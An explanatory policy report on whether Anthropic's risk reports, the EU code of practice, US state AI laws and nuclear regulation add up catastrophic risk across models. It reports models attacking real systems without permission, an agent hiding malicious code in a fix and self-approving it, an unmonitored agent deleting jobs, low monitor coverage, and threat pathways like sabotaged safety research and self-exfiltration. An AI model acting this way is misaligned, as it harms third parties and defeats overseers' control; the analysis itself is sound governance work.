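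The appendix still improves on the old competitor clause in one respect, because the new commitments can only tighten Anthropic's safeguards. They apply when competitors are careful or far behind. Version 3.1 made explicit in April 2026 that Anthropic remains free to pause in other circumstances too, and Anthropic says it would strongly consider doing so to make its models safer.

Anthropic has revised the threshold for automated research twice, in versions 3.1 and 3.4. Under the second revision, which took effect on 8 July 2026, the "doubling" test measures the actual pace of AI progress rather than how much AI tools have sped it up. If AI tools doubled the pace of research while a chip shortage halved it, the pace would be unchanged and the model would stay below the threshold. Anthropic argues that a steady pace gives little reason to expect runaway acceleration. But the same model could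 then fall above or below the threshold depending on the supply of chips.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi expects any frontier developer to change or otherwise get around its threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He expects developers to be just as flexible in the other direction, when a model is plainly dangerous but technically below the threshold. A numerical budget would face the same pressure, because a company that sets its own limit can also raise it.

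### What a Risk Report has to cover

Anthropic had earlier reported on a narrower risk. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed only the risk that the models deployed in summer 2025 might act against the company's intentions and contribute to a later catastrophe. They judged this risk very low but not fully negligible.

The policy now requires a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must cover every model available to the public on a chosen "coverage date", which can be up to 30 days before publication. It must cover an internal model only if Anthropic decides that the model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models in earlier reports. Any model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research automatically meets this threshold.

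This list does not include everything that belongs in a developer's total. It leaves out models that are still in training and not yet in use. It can also leave out an internal model that is about as dangerous as one in an earlier report, although a second such model may add to the total risk. The list can also go out of date quickly. The August 2026 report had a coverage date of 15 July, so it did not cover Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released soon afterwards.

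Between reports, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis if it releases a model that is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, or finds that an internal model poses significantly greater risks. It published the *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April. That spring, the company rated the risk "very low, but higher than for" earlier models. The risk had risen while the label stayed the same, which could happen several times before the label changed.

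### The February 2026 ratings

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published with version 3.0, describes itself as an assessment of the company's activities as a whole and includes models that only Anthropic's staff use. It covers four kinds of catastrophic risk. The first is sabotage by AI models with access to important systems. The second is automated research that speeds up technology so much that it upsets the balance of power or produces dangerous AI. The third is individuals or small groups making known chemical or biological weapons, and the fourth is better-resourced teams making new ones, which could be far deadlier than COVID-19.

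On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) describes Risk Reports as quantifying risk across all its deployed models. In the February report, it rates risks with phrases such as "very low but not negligible" and does not attach a probability, a period or a number of deaths to them. It uses "catastrophic" in its plain meaning, for harms such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems. Anthropic says in a footnote that it sometimes roughly estimates expected damage by multiplying the probability of each harm by its size and adding up the results. That is close to the calculation a budget would need, but Anthropic uses it to choose which risks to study.

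Most of the analysis concerns Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's most capable model. For known weapons, Anthropic also looks at Claude Sonnet 4, the strongest model with only the company's lighter safeguards. Studying the most dangerous model first makes sense, especially when the others resemble it, but that model's risk is only a lower bound on the developer's total risk.

The categories also overlap. Anthropic defines the sabotage it worries about partly by its effect on other risks, and gives the example of a 50% proportional increase in the chance of a global catastrophe like those it discusses under automated research. If that chance were 1%, another invented figure, such sabotage would raise it to 1.5%. Simply adding the two categories might count the extra half a percentage point twice.

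Anthropic's effect on other developers is even harder to measure. Competitors might copy its models' abilities by training on their outputs (distillation), or work out how it achieved its results. Its commercial success also attracts investment into AI generally. This could lead others to build dangerous systems sooner, even if Anthropic's own models were safe. The company calls these effects "meaningful caveats" to its low ratings, but is unsure whether faster progress raises or lowers risk overall. It suggests, for instance, that faster progress might preserve democracies' lead over authoritarian states.

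### Two measures that are not Anthropic's total

For each category, Anthropic considers two levels of risk. "Marginal" risk is what its systems add to the risk from other developers' systems. "Absolute" risk is the level the whole industry would impose if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's. This is unusual, since "absolute" normally means the total level of an actual risk. Anthropic also uses the term inconsistently, since version 3.4 of its policy sometimes uses "absolute risk" to mean the risk that remains after the company's safeguards.

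Suppose that all of Anthropic's models together have a 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe within a year. Suppose also that most of this comes from misuse, and that most attackers could switch to a competitor's model. Anthropic's marginal risk might then be only 0.1 percentage points. If there were five developers just like Anthropic and their risks were independent, its "absolute" risk would be:

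1 − 0.995^5 ≈ 2.5%

Anthropic's own total of 0.5% differs from both figures, and a reader could not work it out from them without knowing the number of developers and how much their risks depended on each other. If all five developers shared a flaw that would make them fail together, the "absolute" figure would drop to 0.5% and happen to equal Anthropic's total.

Under the hypothetical measure, unlike the marginal one, Anthropic cannot improve its rating by pointing to a reckless competitor, because it assumes every competitor is a copy of Anthropic. The measure helps regulators judge whether the company's practices would be safe if every developer adopted them. To run a risk budget, though, the company would need to know how much risk its actual models pose in total this month, and whether the budget has room for another model.

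The summary table in the February report gives a single rating for each category and does not specify which of the two measures the rating expresses.

### How Anthropic reaches its overall judgement

Anthropic gives its overall judgement in Section 6.3 of the February report. It believes that risks are low for each of the four categories, with the caveat that the acceleration of other developers is difficult to analyse. It also concludes that its development and deployment so far "pass a societal cost-benefit test", because they keep the company in a position to do beneficial things.

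Anthropic never combines the four ratings. Four low risks may well add up to a low total, but how low depends on figures the company has not given. Section 6.3 also presents the overall risk assessment and the comparison with benefits together, whereas the policy lists them separately.

The benefits come from Anthropic being a frontier developer at all. The company mentions helping scientists and non-profit organisations, making safety practices cheap enough for others to adopt, and informing governments about AI. Its examples include a 70–75% discount for non-profits and more than 10,000 scientists who used its research connectors in a 28-day period. It does not weigh any of these benefits against a quantified risk.

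Unlike a budget, a cost-benefit test also allows greater benefits to justify greater risk. If the risk doubled and Anthropic judged that the benefits had doubled too, the test would give the same result, but a budget would have less room for other risks. Anthropic expects its discussion of benefits to become more important "if and when risks rise". Under a budget, rising risk would eventually require reductions, however large the benefits were.

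The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do in response. If Anthropic finds that the industry-wide risk from systems like its own is high and goes ahead partly because its marginal risk is small, the policy requires it to explain what it knows about competitors, how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects and what it has done to encourage regulation. If the argument about marginal risk plays a major role, the report must be approved by both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that chooses some of Anthropic's directors. These steps make it harder for Anthropic to use competitors as an excuse without saying so, but they do not require it to reduce its risk.

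### METR's review of the evidence on automated research

Anthropic rated the risk from automated research "very low", the most confident of its four ratings. METR (2026) externally reviewed that part of the February report and found that Anthropic had not adequately supported the conclusion.

Anthropic argued that if Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily do the work of the company's entry-level researchers, it could not automate research in general, so the risk from such automation must be very low. The model scored so well on most tests that they could no longer measure the limits of its abilities. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic therefore relied mainly on an internal survey of 16 staff members for evidence.

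Sixteen people who use a model every day may know it well, but their answers depend on what each counts as doing a colleague's job. They also work for the company whose risk is being assessed. A survey this small cannot distinguish a very low risk from a low one, which is the distinction Anthropic's scale relies on.

METR published both its original review and an updated one because Anthropic was planning to change the report. METR expected the public version to include the changes that the updated review anticipated, and promised another update if anything else in the new version materially affected its opinions. Judging by this exchange, outside review can lead a company to revise a risk report within months. However, Anthropic's policy requires outside review only if a report covers a highly capable model and omits information that an outside researcher would need to assess the risk. Since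 version 3.2 of the policy, in April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has also been able to request a review. According to thezvi, the Trust did not request one for the August report; he thinks it should next time.

### The August 2026 ratings

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August 2026. Its two most important models were Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model, "Model 2", which was slightly more capable overall. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a cybersecurity blogger's account of the 186-page report, gives the new ratings. The table compares them with February's.

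| Category | February 2026 | August 2026, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage, renamed "misalignment in high-stakes settings" | Very low but not negligible | Low |
| Automated research | Very low | Low, with less confidence |
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Very low but not negligible | Higher than before, but no higher than low |
| New chemical and biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

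The blogger counts only two increases and says the rating for automated research stayed at "low". In the February table it was "very low", so either this rating also rose or Anthropic had already changed it after METR's review.

Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) attributes the higher misalignment rating to recent cybersecurity incidents. The main one occurred between 25 and 28 July, when the UK's AI Security Institute ran a hacking exercise 122 times with several models, after removing their usual safeguards and giving them internet access. In ten runs, models attacked or interfered with real targets without permission. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorized actions, and an OpenAI model took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to hide malicious code inside a genuine software fix and used a second account to approve it.

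Anthropic had not yet seen the transcripts of these runs when it published its report. According to both bloggers, Anthropic thought its formal arguments still supported "very low" but chose "low" because it had become less certain. That caution is sensible, and a numerical budget would need a similar rule, so that a company that knows less about its risk has to assume the risk is higher. But a reader who sees only the word "low" cannot tell how much of the increase comes from greater danger rather than greater uncertainty.

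Readers also can't tell how much the company's total risk has changed. Suppose "very low" meant a yearly chance of 0.1% and "low" meant 1%. The four risks would have added up to 1.3% in February and, if all four had reached "low", to 4% in August. The total lies between the largest single risk, which would be 1% both times, and the sum. It would therefore have been between 1% and 1.3% in February and between 1% and 4% in August. It might have tripled or hardly changed, without any category being rated above "low".

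The evidence on automated research had become more worrying and harder to interpret. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Claude wrote a large majority of the code Anthropic added to its products, and that AI had made the company's research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. On a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5.

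Anthropic's reports have no separate category for cyberattacks, although cyberattacks did more than anything else to change the ratings. thezvi understands the argument that they may not be catastrophic enough alone, but thinks Anthropic needs to cover them in practice. OpenAI does have a separate category for cybersecurity, so if both companies published totals, those totals would not cover the same dangers.

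### Risks that Anthropic had not noticed

The February rating for known weapons turned out to be based on a mistake. From May 2025 to April 2026, contractors hired by outside suppliers to give feedback on Anthropic's models used them without the classifiers that normally block dangerous biology questions. The Next Web covered the incident in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. About 50,000 people had access. The setting that turned off the classifiers also stopped the system from recording what they would have flagged, which helps explain why nobody noticed for eleven months.

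Anthropic later searched the conversations it had kept and found no evidence of worrying misuse. It argues that someone would need weeks of repeated help to make a biological weapon. There may therefore have been no harm, but the risk was higher than the company believed when it issued its February rating, which assumed that the classifiers were working. If Anthropic had been using a numerical budget, its estimate of the total risk would have been too low for most of a year. A budget would therefore need regular checks that safeguards are switched on, and some margin for failures the checks miss.

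Monitoring inside the company was also patchy. Anthropic uses AI models to read records of how its staff's AI agents behave, but it reads only a sample of some kinds: 25% of the important actions that common coding agents take, and 0.2% of other internal traffic in which models use tools. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the cyber incidents behind the higher rating all happened in the traffic with 0.2% coverage.

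This matters because Anthropic argues that a misbehaving model would probably try several times, and that the company would catch at least one attempt. If a monitor reads a random 0.2% of records and a model makes 100 attempts, the chance that it reads even one of them is:

1 − 0.998^100 ≈ 18%

With 5% coverage, the chance would be over 99%. Other safeguards might still catch the model, but the argument from repeated attempts is weak when coverage is this low.

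In one case, an agent that wasn't being monitored deleted a large number of computing jobs on a sensitive system, and staff found out only because of the damage. thezvi raises a similar doubt about Anthropic's own cyber tests, in which models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and broke into real systems in three incidents. Anthropic noticed only when it reviewed its records after OpenAI's Hugging Face breach. A METR employee spent three weeks in February and March trying to defeat Anthropic's monitoring and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed.

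### A sum for one kind of risk

In the August report, Anthropic did write down a total for one of its categories. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, an explanation on the forum LessWrong, sets out how it works. Anthropic defines misalignment risk as the total catastrophic harm to expect from misaligned behaviour by Mythos 5 and Model 2, after allowing for its safeguards. It then divides the total into three parts:

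total = risk along eight listed pathways + risk along any other pathway + risk from misalignment that somebody causes on purpose

The eight pathways include models that deliberately do poor safety research, poison the training data of later models, copy themselves to outside computers or undermine decisions in governments. For these, Anthropic separates problems it already knows about from unknown ones, and divides the unknown ones into those that would appear in many situations and those that would appear only in particular circumstances. The risk from each is then a product:

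risk = chance that the problem exists × harm if it does × share of that harm the safeguards fail to prevent

| Kind of misalignment | Chance that it exists | Harm if it does | Share not prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High | Low | Low |
| Unknown, in many situations | Very low | Not rated | Somewhat low |
| Unknown, in particular circumstances | Low, together with the harm | (rated with the chance) | Low |

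This has the right form for an aggregate budget, since it adds up expected harm across models and across ways of failing. But the ratings are words, which can't be multiplied. If "high" in the first row means 1 and harm is expressed as a fraction of a full catastrophe, the product is 0.01 when "low" means 0.1 and 0.0001 when "low" means 0.01. thezvi accepts that the formula is true by definition, but doesn't know how anyone would calculate the sum or use it.

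Summing risks constrains the overall rating even when the ratings are words rather than numbers, and Anthropic seems not to have followed this through. It rated the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low". The total risk cannot be smaller than one of its parts, so, as thezvi observes, the overall rating had to be at least "low" before Anthropic added any caution for uncertainty.

The terms also depend on each other. Much of the argument assumes that models cannot yet plan or act against the company without leaving evidence. If this is wrong, Anthropic's finding that it has seen no severe misalignment means much less, and its safeguards are less likely to stop the harm. Anthropic recognises that many of its other claims would fail together in that case. Estimating the terms separately and multiplying them could therefore give a figure that is far too low.

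Both bloggers who examined the list of pathways doubt that it is complete. The LessWrong author finds Anthropic's case for the remaining pathways unsatisfying because it amounts to saying that the company tried hard to think of others. thezvi argues that eight dangers the company has specifically prepared for are a poor guide to how it would cope with one it had not thought of.

### What followed from the higher ratings

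Anthropic said it did not plan to release Model 2, but Axios reported that the company was not slowing development broadly. It is hard to tell whether the ratings led to the decision on Model 2. The model might be too dangerous to release, but thezvi suggests that it might also be too specialised for customers, or that Anthropic might not want to help its competitors. Around the same time, Anthropic paused some of its riskier training, which it described in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), a post about the cyber incidents.

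The company again concluded that its work passed the societal cost-benefit test, according to Benzinga. The policy does not require Anthropic to restrict a model, delay a training run or add a safeguard when a rating rises from "very low" to "low". It requires the extra explanations and approvals only when Anthropic judges the industry-wide risk to be high. Anthropic must publish its next ratings by mid-February 2027 under the policy.

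## What the EU code of practice and US state laws count

None of the main European and American rules on frontier AI requires a developer to add up the risks from all its models. Under the EU's code of practice, a developer judges each model separately. Laws in California, New York and Illinois define catastrophic risk by what one model could contribute to in a single incident. All four leave the developer to decide how much risk is acceptable, but they give regulators some of the information needed to estimate the total risk.

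### How a company decides that a model is acceptable

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", which comes from the most advanced capabilities and can spread widely. The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes one way to meet these duties. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the code is voluntary. A company that does not use it must still comply with the Act. The experts who led the drafting expected the duties to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the text, *Safety & Security Chapter*.

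A company using the code must assess at least four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, large-scale cyberattacks, and the manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers. For each risk, the company defines "systemic risk tiers", which must be measurable and based on what a model can do, and may also include estimates of risk. At least one tier must lie above the level the model has reached, so a company whose model reaches the top tier has to add another.

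The company then explains how it will use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and why that method is sound. The code contains no figure for acceptable risk. Companies must estimate the probability and severity of each harm, but they may do so in words. The code's examples run from a rating of "moderate" to a percentage range combined with a range of damage in euros.

A company must also leave a safety margin in case the model becomes more capable after the assessment, tests underestimate it, or people bypass or switch off its safeguards. Such a margin might have covered Anthropic's eleven months without biology filters for some contractors, although the code lets the company decide how large the margin should be.

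If the risks are unacceptable, the company must stop developing, selling or using the model until it has reduced them. It may have to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It must also act if it can reasonably foresee that the risks will soon be unacceptable. This requirement is similar to a trigger level, but it applies to each model separately, so a company could have several models just inside the limit and no duty to cut back.

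### The "overall" risk of one model

The code requires companies to judge "the overall systemic risk" as well as each separate risk. "Overall" most naturally means all the risks of one model together, because the decision concerns the risks "stemming from the model", though it could also be read as a developer's total. The code gives no method for combining the risks. Marta Ziosi, who was a vice-chair of one of the groups that drafted the chapter, found in a later paper that companies often have no rule for combining them.

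The code adds up risk across versions of the same model. Its glossary defines a model's systemic risk as coming from all its versions "in aggregate", including the most advanced, the most widely used and those with few safeguards. A company that offers ten versions of one model therefore can't assess each version in isolation, though it can still assess ten different models that way.

Some other provisions cover more than one model. The code's list of possible sources of risk includes interactions with other AI systems, so a careful company would consider whether someone could combine its new model with an older one. A company may also write a single report for several models if it cannot explain its assessment of one without the others. It must review its whole safety framework if the risks from "at least one" of its models are likely to have become unacceptable, but the code does not require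 a review because of an increase alone in the number of models with acceptable risks.

The code includes a post-AI baseline for security. Its security commitment doesn't cover a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. This exemption resembles Google DeepMind's option of lower security, and it covers more models as more capable open models are released.

### Models judged similar to earlier ones

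Companies get lighter treatment for a "similarly safe or safer model". They make this judgement separately for each risk, by comparing the model with a "safe reference model", and all of these conditions must hold:

- The company foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant quick tests, within a negligible margin of error. The company may ignore minor increases in capability that don't materially increase the risk.
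- The company knows of no other difference that would materially increase the risk.

A model that qualifies does not need testing by independent outside evaluators, and the company does not need to publish a summary of its report on the model. If the model qualifies for every risk, the company also does not need to update that report every six months.

A chain of such comparisons could in theory hide a large increase. Suppose a reference model scores 60 on a test of biological knowledge and the company treats one extra point as negligible. If each new model became the reference for the next, the tenth could score 70 even though no outside evaluator had tested the models in between.

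Whether the code permits such a chain depends on which models can serve as references. A reference must have been on the market before the code appeared in July 2025, or have completed the full risk assessment with an acceptable result. If a model stops qualifying as a reference, the company has six months to find another or complete the "previously exempted" parts of the assessment for the models that depended on it. This wording suggests that a model with exemptions has not completed the full assessment and cannot become a reference itself. On that reading, every comparison is with a fully assessed model or one from before July 2025, so scores cannot rise gradually from one model to the next. A company could argue instead that it has completed a model's assessment once it has done everything the code required for that model. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these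 models, could settle the question with guidance.

The older models can serve as references without a full assessment. This weakness is limited because those models are now well behind the frontier, so new frontier models would fail the comparison. Smaller and cheaper models are more likely to pass.

The stricter reading fixes the reference, which keeps each model's risk from rising, but it still does not limit how many models can be similar to that reference. Suppose the twenty models at 0.1% each in the earlier example were a reference and nineteen equally dangerous successors. Every successor would pass the comparison, although the total risk could approach 2%. The Commission would need to count the models to notice the increase.

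### The Commission's powers

The Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties for these models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require a company to reduce a model's risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For models released before 2 August 2025, companies have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. It is unclear whether the Commission has used these powers against a frontier developer.

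Following the code is not conclusive proof that a company complies with the Act, so the Commission could reject a company's reasons for calling a model acceptable. The Commission would find it harder to object to the company's total risk, because the code does not require companies to justify that total.

### Three similar state laws

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) reports. New York enacted the RAISE Act that December. The state's legislature then rewrote it to resemble California's law, and the two now use the same definition of catastrophic risk, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 in July 2026.

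The strictest duties apply to "large frontier developers", companies that had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year and have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Each must publish a safety framework. With every new or substantially modified model it releases, it must also publish a report that summarises its assessment of catastrophic risk from that model. The laws do not require the company to reassess its older models at the same time.

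| Law | In effect from | Who receives assessments of internal use | Required outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Office of Emergency Services | None |
| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | None |
| Illinois SB 315 | 1 January 2027; some duties from 2028 | Illinois Emergency Management Agency | Yearly, from 2028 |

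None of these laws sets a level of risk at which a developer must stop. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the bill that rewrote the RAISE Act, requires a company to describe the thresholds it uses and to review its safeguards when it decides whether to release a model or use it extensively within the company. The company chooses the thresholds and what happens when a model crosses them. A European company that finds its model unacceptable under the code must hold it back, but in New York that depends on the company's own framework.

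### What a single incident leaves out

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, "arising from a single incident". The text appears in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025). The model must also do one of three things:

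- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be a serious crime such as murder or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- escape the control of its developer or user.

Harm spread over many smaller events doesn't count. If a model contributed to thirty unrelated attacks that each killed 40 people, none of them would legally be a catastrophe, even though 1,200 people would die in total. An earlier draft referred to "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, so a series of attacks by one group could have counted together. But the draft also set a higher threshold than the final law, requiring more than 100 deaths or serious injuries.

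The list of three behaviours excludes other dangers too. The second item does not cover a cyberattack that human hackers direct closely with a model's help, however much damage it does. The list also omits automated research that speeds up AI development, which Anthropic treats as a separate category of catastrophic risk.

The single-incident rule is still compatible with a risk budget, since a budget for catastrophes also counts only events above some level of severity. The phrase "foreseeable and material risk" is a greater difficulty, because it applies to "a frontier model" and has no number attached. If a court took "material" to mean a yearly chance of at least 1%, the twenty models at 0.1% each would pose no catastrophic risk under the law, although their combined risk could be about 2% a year.

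The laws set a stricter baseline than many company policies. They exclude information that is already publicly accessible in a similar form, but only if it comes from "a source other than a foundation model", so a developer cannot use this exclusion by pointing out that a competitor's chatbot gives the same dangerous instructions. The laws are thus closer to a pre-AI baseline than OpenAI's competitor clause.

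### What a regulator could work out

The AI Office receives the most useful information. A company must give it a report on each model, normally unredacted, by the time the model goes on sale. The report estimates each risk, describes the safeguards and explains how the company uses the model to develop others. If three reports each estimated a yearly chance of catastrophe between 0.1% and 0.5%, for harms of the same severity, the AI Office could conclude that the models' total risk was between 0.1% and 1.5%. It could not calculate this range if the reports rated the risks in words. It could narrow the range by checking whether the models relied on the same safeguards.

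Even numerical reports would leave gaps. Six-monthly updates cover only a company's most capable models on the market, so estimates for its other models may go out of date. A model that a company never sells, as Anthropic planned for Model 2, might never have its own report. The AI Office would also need enough staff to do the work. The experts who led the code's drafting said in 2025 that nobody there had the job of following frontier developments, and they wanted its AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff.

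State regulators will know more about internal use but less about the size of the risks. In all three states, large developers must send summaries of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from using their own frontier models internally, normally every three months. A developer could send one assessment of all its internal models together, which would cover a large part of its total risk. But if it has assessed them only one at a time, it does not have to do anything more. New York and Illinois exempt the summaries from their freedom of information laws, so the public will not see them unless the developer publishes them. Anthropic's public Risk Reports already cover more models together than any of these laws requires.

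Developers will also have to report "critical safety incidents" to the states, within 72 hours in New York and Illinois. Most kinds of incident count only if someone has died or been injured or a catastrophe has occurred. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring in a way that shows a materially greater risk. Anthropic's missing biology filters would probably not have qualified. The EU code would more plausibly have required an updated report on the affected models, because a company must update its report when its reasons for calling the risk acceptable no longer hold.

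From 2028, New York will publish an annual summary of the incidents reported to it, and Illinois will do the same from 2029. These summaries count past events, so they are a poor measure of the risk of rare disasters. A developer with a 2% yearly chance of catastrophe would, on average, have none to report in 98 years out of 100.

### Audits of a company's own promises

SB 53 provides few ways to find out whether a company is following its framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the suspicions of California's Attorney General. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* goes further by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have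 a financial interest in the other, and the auditor can see unredacted versions of what the developer publishes.

The auditor checks whether the company has substantially complied with the law and how good its internal controls are, but does not have to judge whether the risk is acceptable. An auditor could read the assessments of all twenty models in the earlier example, find each one in order and sign the report without adding up the models' risks.

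The audit would be much more relevant to aggregate risk if a company put a budget in its framework. New York and Illinois require large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish, so a voluntary limit on total risk would become a legal obligation. In Illinois the auditor would have to report a material breach, and the Attorney General could seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). These are small sums for a frontier developer; by comparison, the EU could fine a company with $20 billion in annual revenue up to $600 million.

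A company could also avoid the penalty by raising its limit before exceeding it. It would have to publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days, but the state could not refuse the change. A company that never sets a limit avoids both the penalty and the embarrassment of publicly justifying a higher one, so the laws give cautious lawyers a reason to keep numbers out of safety frameworks.

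## How nuclear power and rocket launches keep a running total

US regulators have long used numerical limits on the risk of rare accidents in two industries, nuclear power and space launch. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) considers both the risk a proposed change would add to a reactor and the risk the reactor already poses. Regulatory Guide 1.174, *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), describes this method. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses commercial launches, adds up the risks from several hazards but applies its limit to each flight separately, so the total yearly risk can grow with the number of launches.

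### Core damage frequency

A reactor's core damage frequency is how many times a year, on average, engineers expect an accident to damage its core severely. A frequency of 10^-4 a year means one such accident in 10,000 years of operation. Engineers calculate it through a probabilistic risk assessment. They list the events that could start an accident, such as a broken pipe, a fire or an earthquake, and work out which safety systems would have to fail for the core to overheat.

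Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plant loses outside power once every 50 years, and that its backup cooling then has a 1 in 2,000 chance of failing. This sequence adds 0.02 × 0.0005, or 10^-5 a year, to the plant's core damage frequency, which is the sum of all such contributions.

Core damage does not necessarily harm anyone outside the plant, because a containment building surrounds the reactor. The NRC therefore also uses a "large early release frequency", which counts only accidents where radioactive material escapes before emergency measures can protect people nearby.

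In 1986 the NRC adopted safety goals that define an acceptable risk from nuclear plants as 0.1% of the other risks the public faces. Core damage frequency is a proxy for the risk of fatal cancer, and large early release frequency is a proxy for the risk of early death. Plant owners could estimate deaths directly, but this would take a more extensive assessment with its own uncertainties.

Frontier AI developers also use a stand-in when they set thresholds for capability instead of risk. But the NRC derived its frequencies from an acceptable level of harm, and AI developers have not agreed on such a level.

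### Judging the increase and the total together

The guide applies when a plant's owner asks to change the design or operation that the NRC has licensed, for example by testing some valves less often. How the NRC treats the request depends on the size of the increase:

| Increase in core damage frequency | Treatment of the request |
|---|---|
| Below 10^-6 a year | The NRC considers it without requiring a calculation of the plant's total |
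| 10^-6 to 10^-5 a year | The NRC considers it only if the owner can reasonably show that the total is below 10^-4 a year |
| Above 10^-5 a year | The NRC would not normally consider it |

The corresponding figures for large early releases are ten times lower, and a request has to satisfy both sets.

The same change can therefore be acceptable at one plant and not at another. If two plants each propose an increase of 5×10^-6, the NRC would consider the request from the plant with a total of 5×10^-5, but normally not the request from the plant with a total of 1.2×10^-4. A rule based only on marginal risk would treat both requests the same way.

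The lowest band could still allow risk to build up through many small changes. Ten changes of 9×10^-7 each would pass without a calculation of the plant's total risk, yet together they would add 9×10^-6, close to the largest increase the NRC would normally consider in a single request. Under the guide, owners should therefore track the cumulative effect of their changes. If there are signs that a plant's total risk may be well above 10^-4, its owner should look for ways to reduce the risk instead of increasing it.

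Ideally, the plant's risk model already includes every past change, so the next calculation starts from the plant's current state. The owner should list any changes it has submitted to the NRC but not yet added to the model, with each one's calculated effect, the equipment involved and any compensating measures. The NRC wants this record partly to see trends and partly as evidence that owners use risk models to reduce risk as well as to justify increases.

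Owners can also submit several changes together, some that raise the risk and others that lower it. The NRC expects them to assess each change separately as well as the combined effect, and it restricts what they can offset. An owner should not use a reduction in risk from unlikely events, such as earthquakes, to offset an increase in risk from fairly likely ones, such as a ruptured steam generator tube. An AI developer that kept a running total would also have to decide whether better protection against one danger could offset more risk from another.

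The bands are guidelines, not fixed limits. The NRC describes the lines between them as "intentionally blurry", partly because the models are too approximate to place a change precisely on one side. It reviews a request more intensively as the request approaches a boundary. If a change is near or slightly over the guideline, the owner should explain the cumulative effect of earlier changes, whether a smaller increase would do, and what benefit the change brings. Owners have less freedom when they approve changes without asking the NRC. They cannot treat such a change as acceptable if it exceeds the guidelines, but they can submit it to the NRC for review.

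The guide restricts increases much more firmly than it requires reductions. Its use is voluntary, the NRC does not impose it on existing plants, and a plant with a total above 10^-4 does not have to shut down because of it. An aggregate budget for an AI developer would have to go further, since its purpose is to make the developer cut back.

A favourable calculation is only one of five conditions. The change must also comply with existing regulations (unless the owner is asking for an exemption), keep adequate safety margins, preserve several independent layers of protection, and come with a plan for monitoring its effects. The layers are there partly because a risk model cannot include kinds of accident that nobody has thought of.

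### Temporary risk during maintenance

A yearly average can hide short periods of much greater danger. An NRC (1997) paper described how many plants had begun to do substantial maintenance while the reactor was running, with several pieces of equipment out of service at once. The plants' licences limited how long certain equipment could be out of service, but the regulations were not written with this practice in mind. A plant could comply with the rules, have a low baseline risk and still go through brief "spikes" of significant risk.

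In July 1999 the NRC added paragraph (a)(4) to its maintenance rule, 10 CFR 50.65. Plant owners must assess and manage the increase in risk from maintenance before they start the work. The rule sets no numerical limit, and the details are in an industry guideline, NUMARC 93-01, whose third revision changed substantially to reflect the new requirement. The NRC endorsed the relevant section, and its inspectors look for owners who repeatedly skip the assessments or take inadequate precautions when the risk exceeds a threshold for action.

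EPRI (2003), the electricity industry's research institute, found that most US plants used risk models to plan maintenance, but that the models, criteria and thresholds varied from plant to plant. It still concluded that the models had substantially improved safety and efficiency.

The calculation itself is short. Suppose a plant normally has a core damage frequency of 2×10^-5 a year, and that taking a pump out of service raises it to 10^-4 for seven days. The extra probability of core damage is the increase multiplied by the fraction of a year that it lasts:

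(10^-4 − 2×10^-5) × 7/365 ≈ 1.5×10^-6

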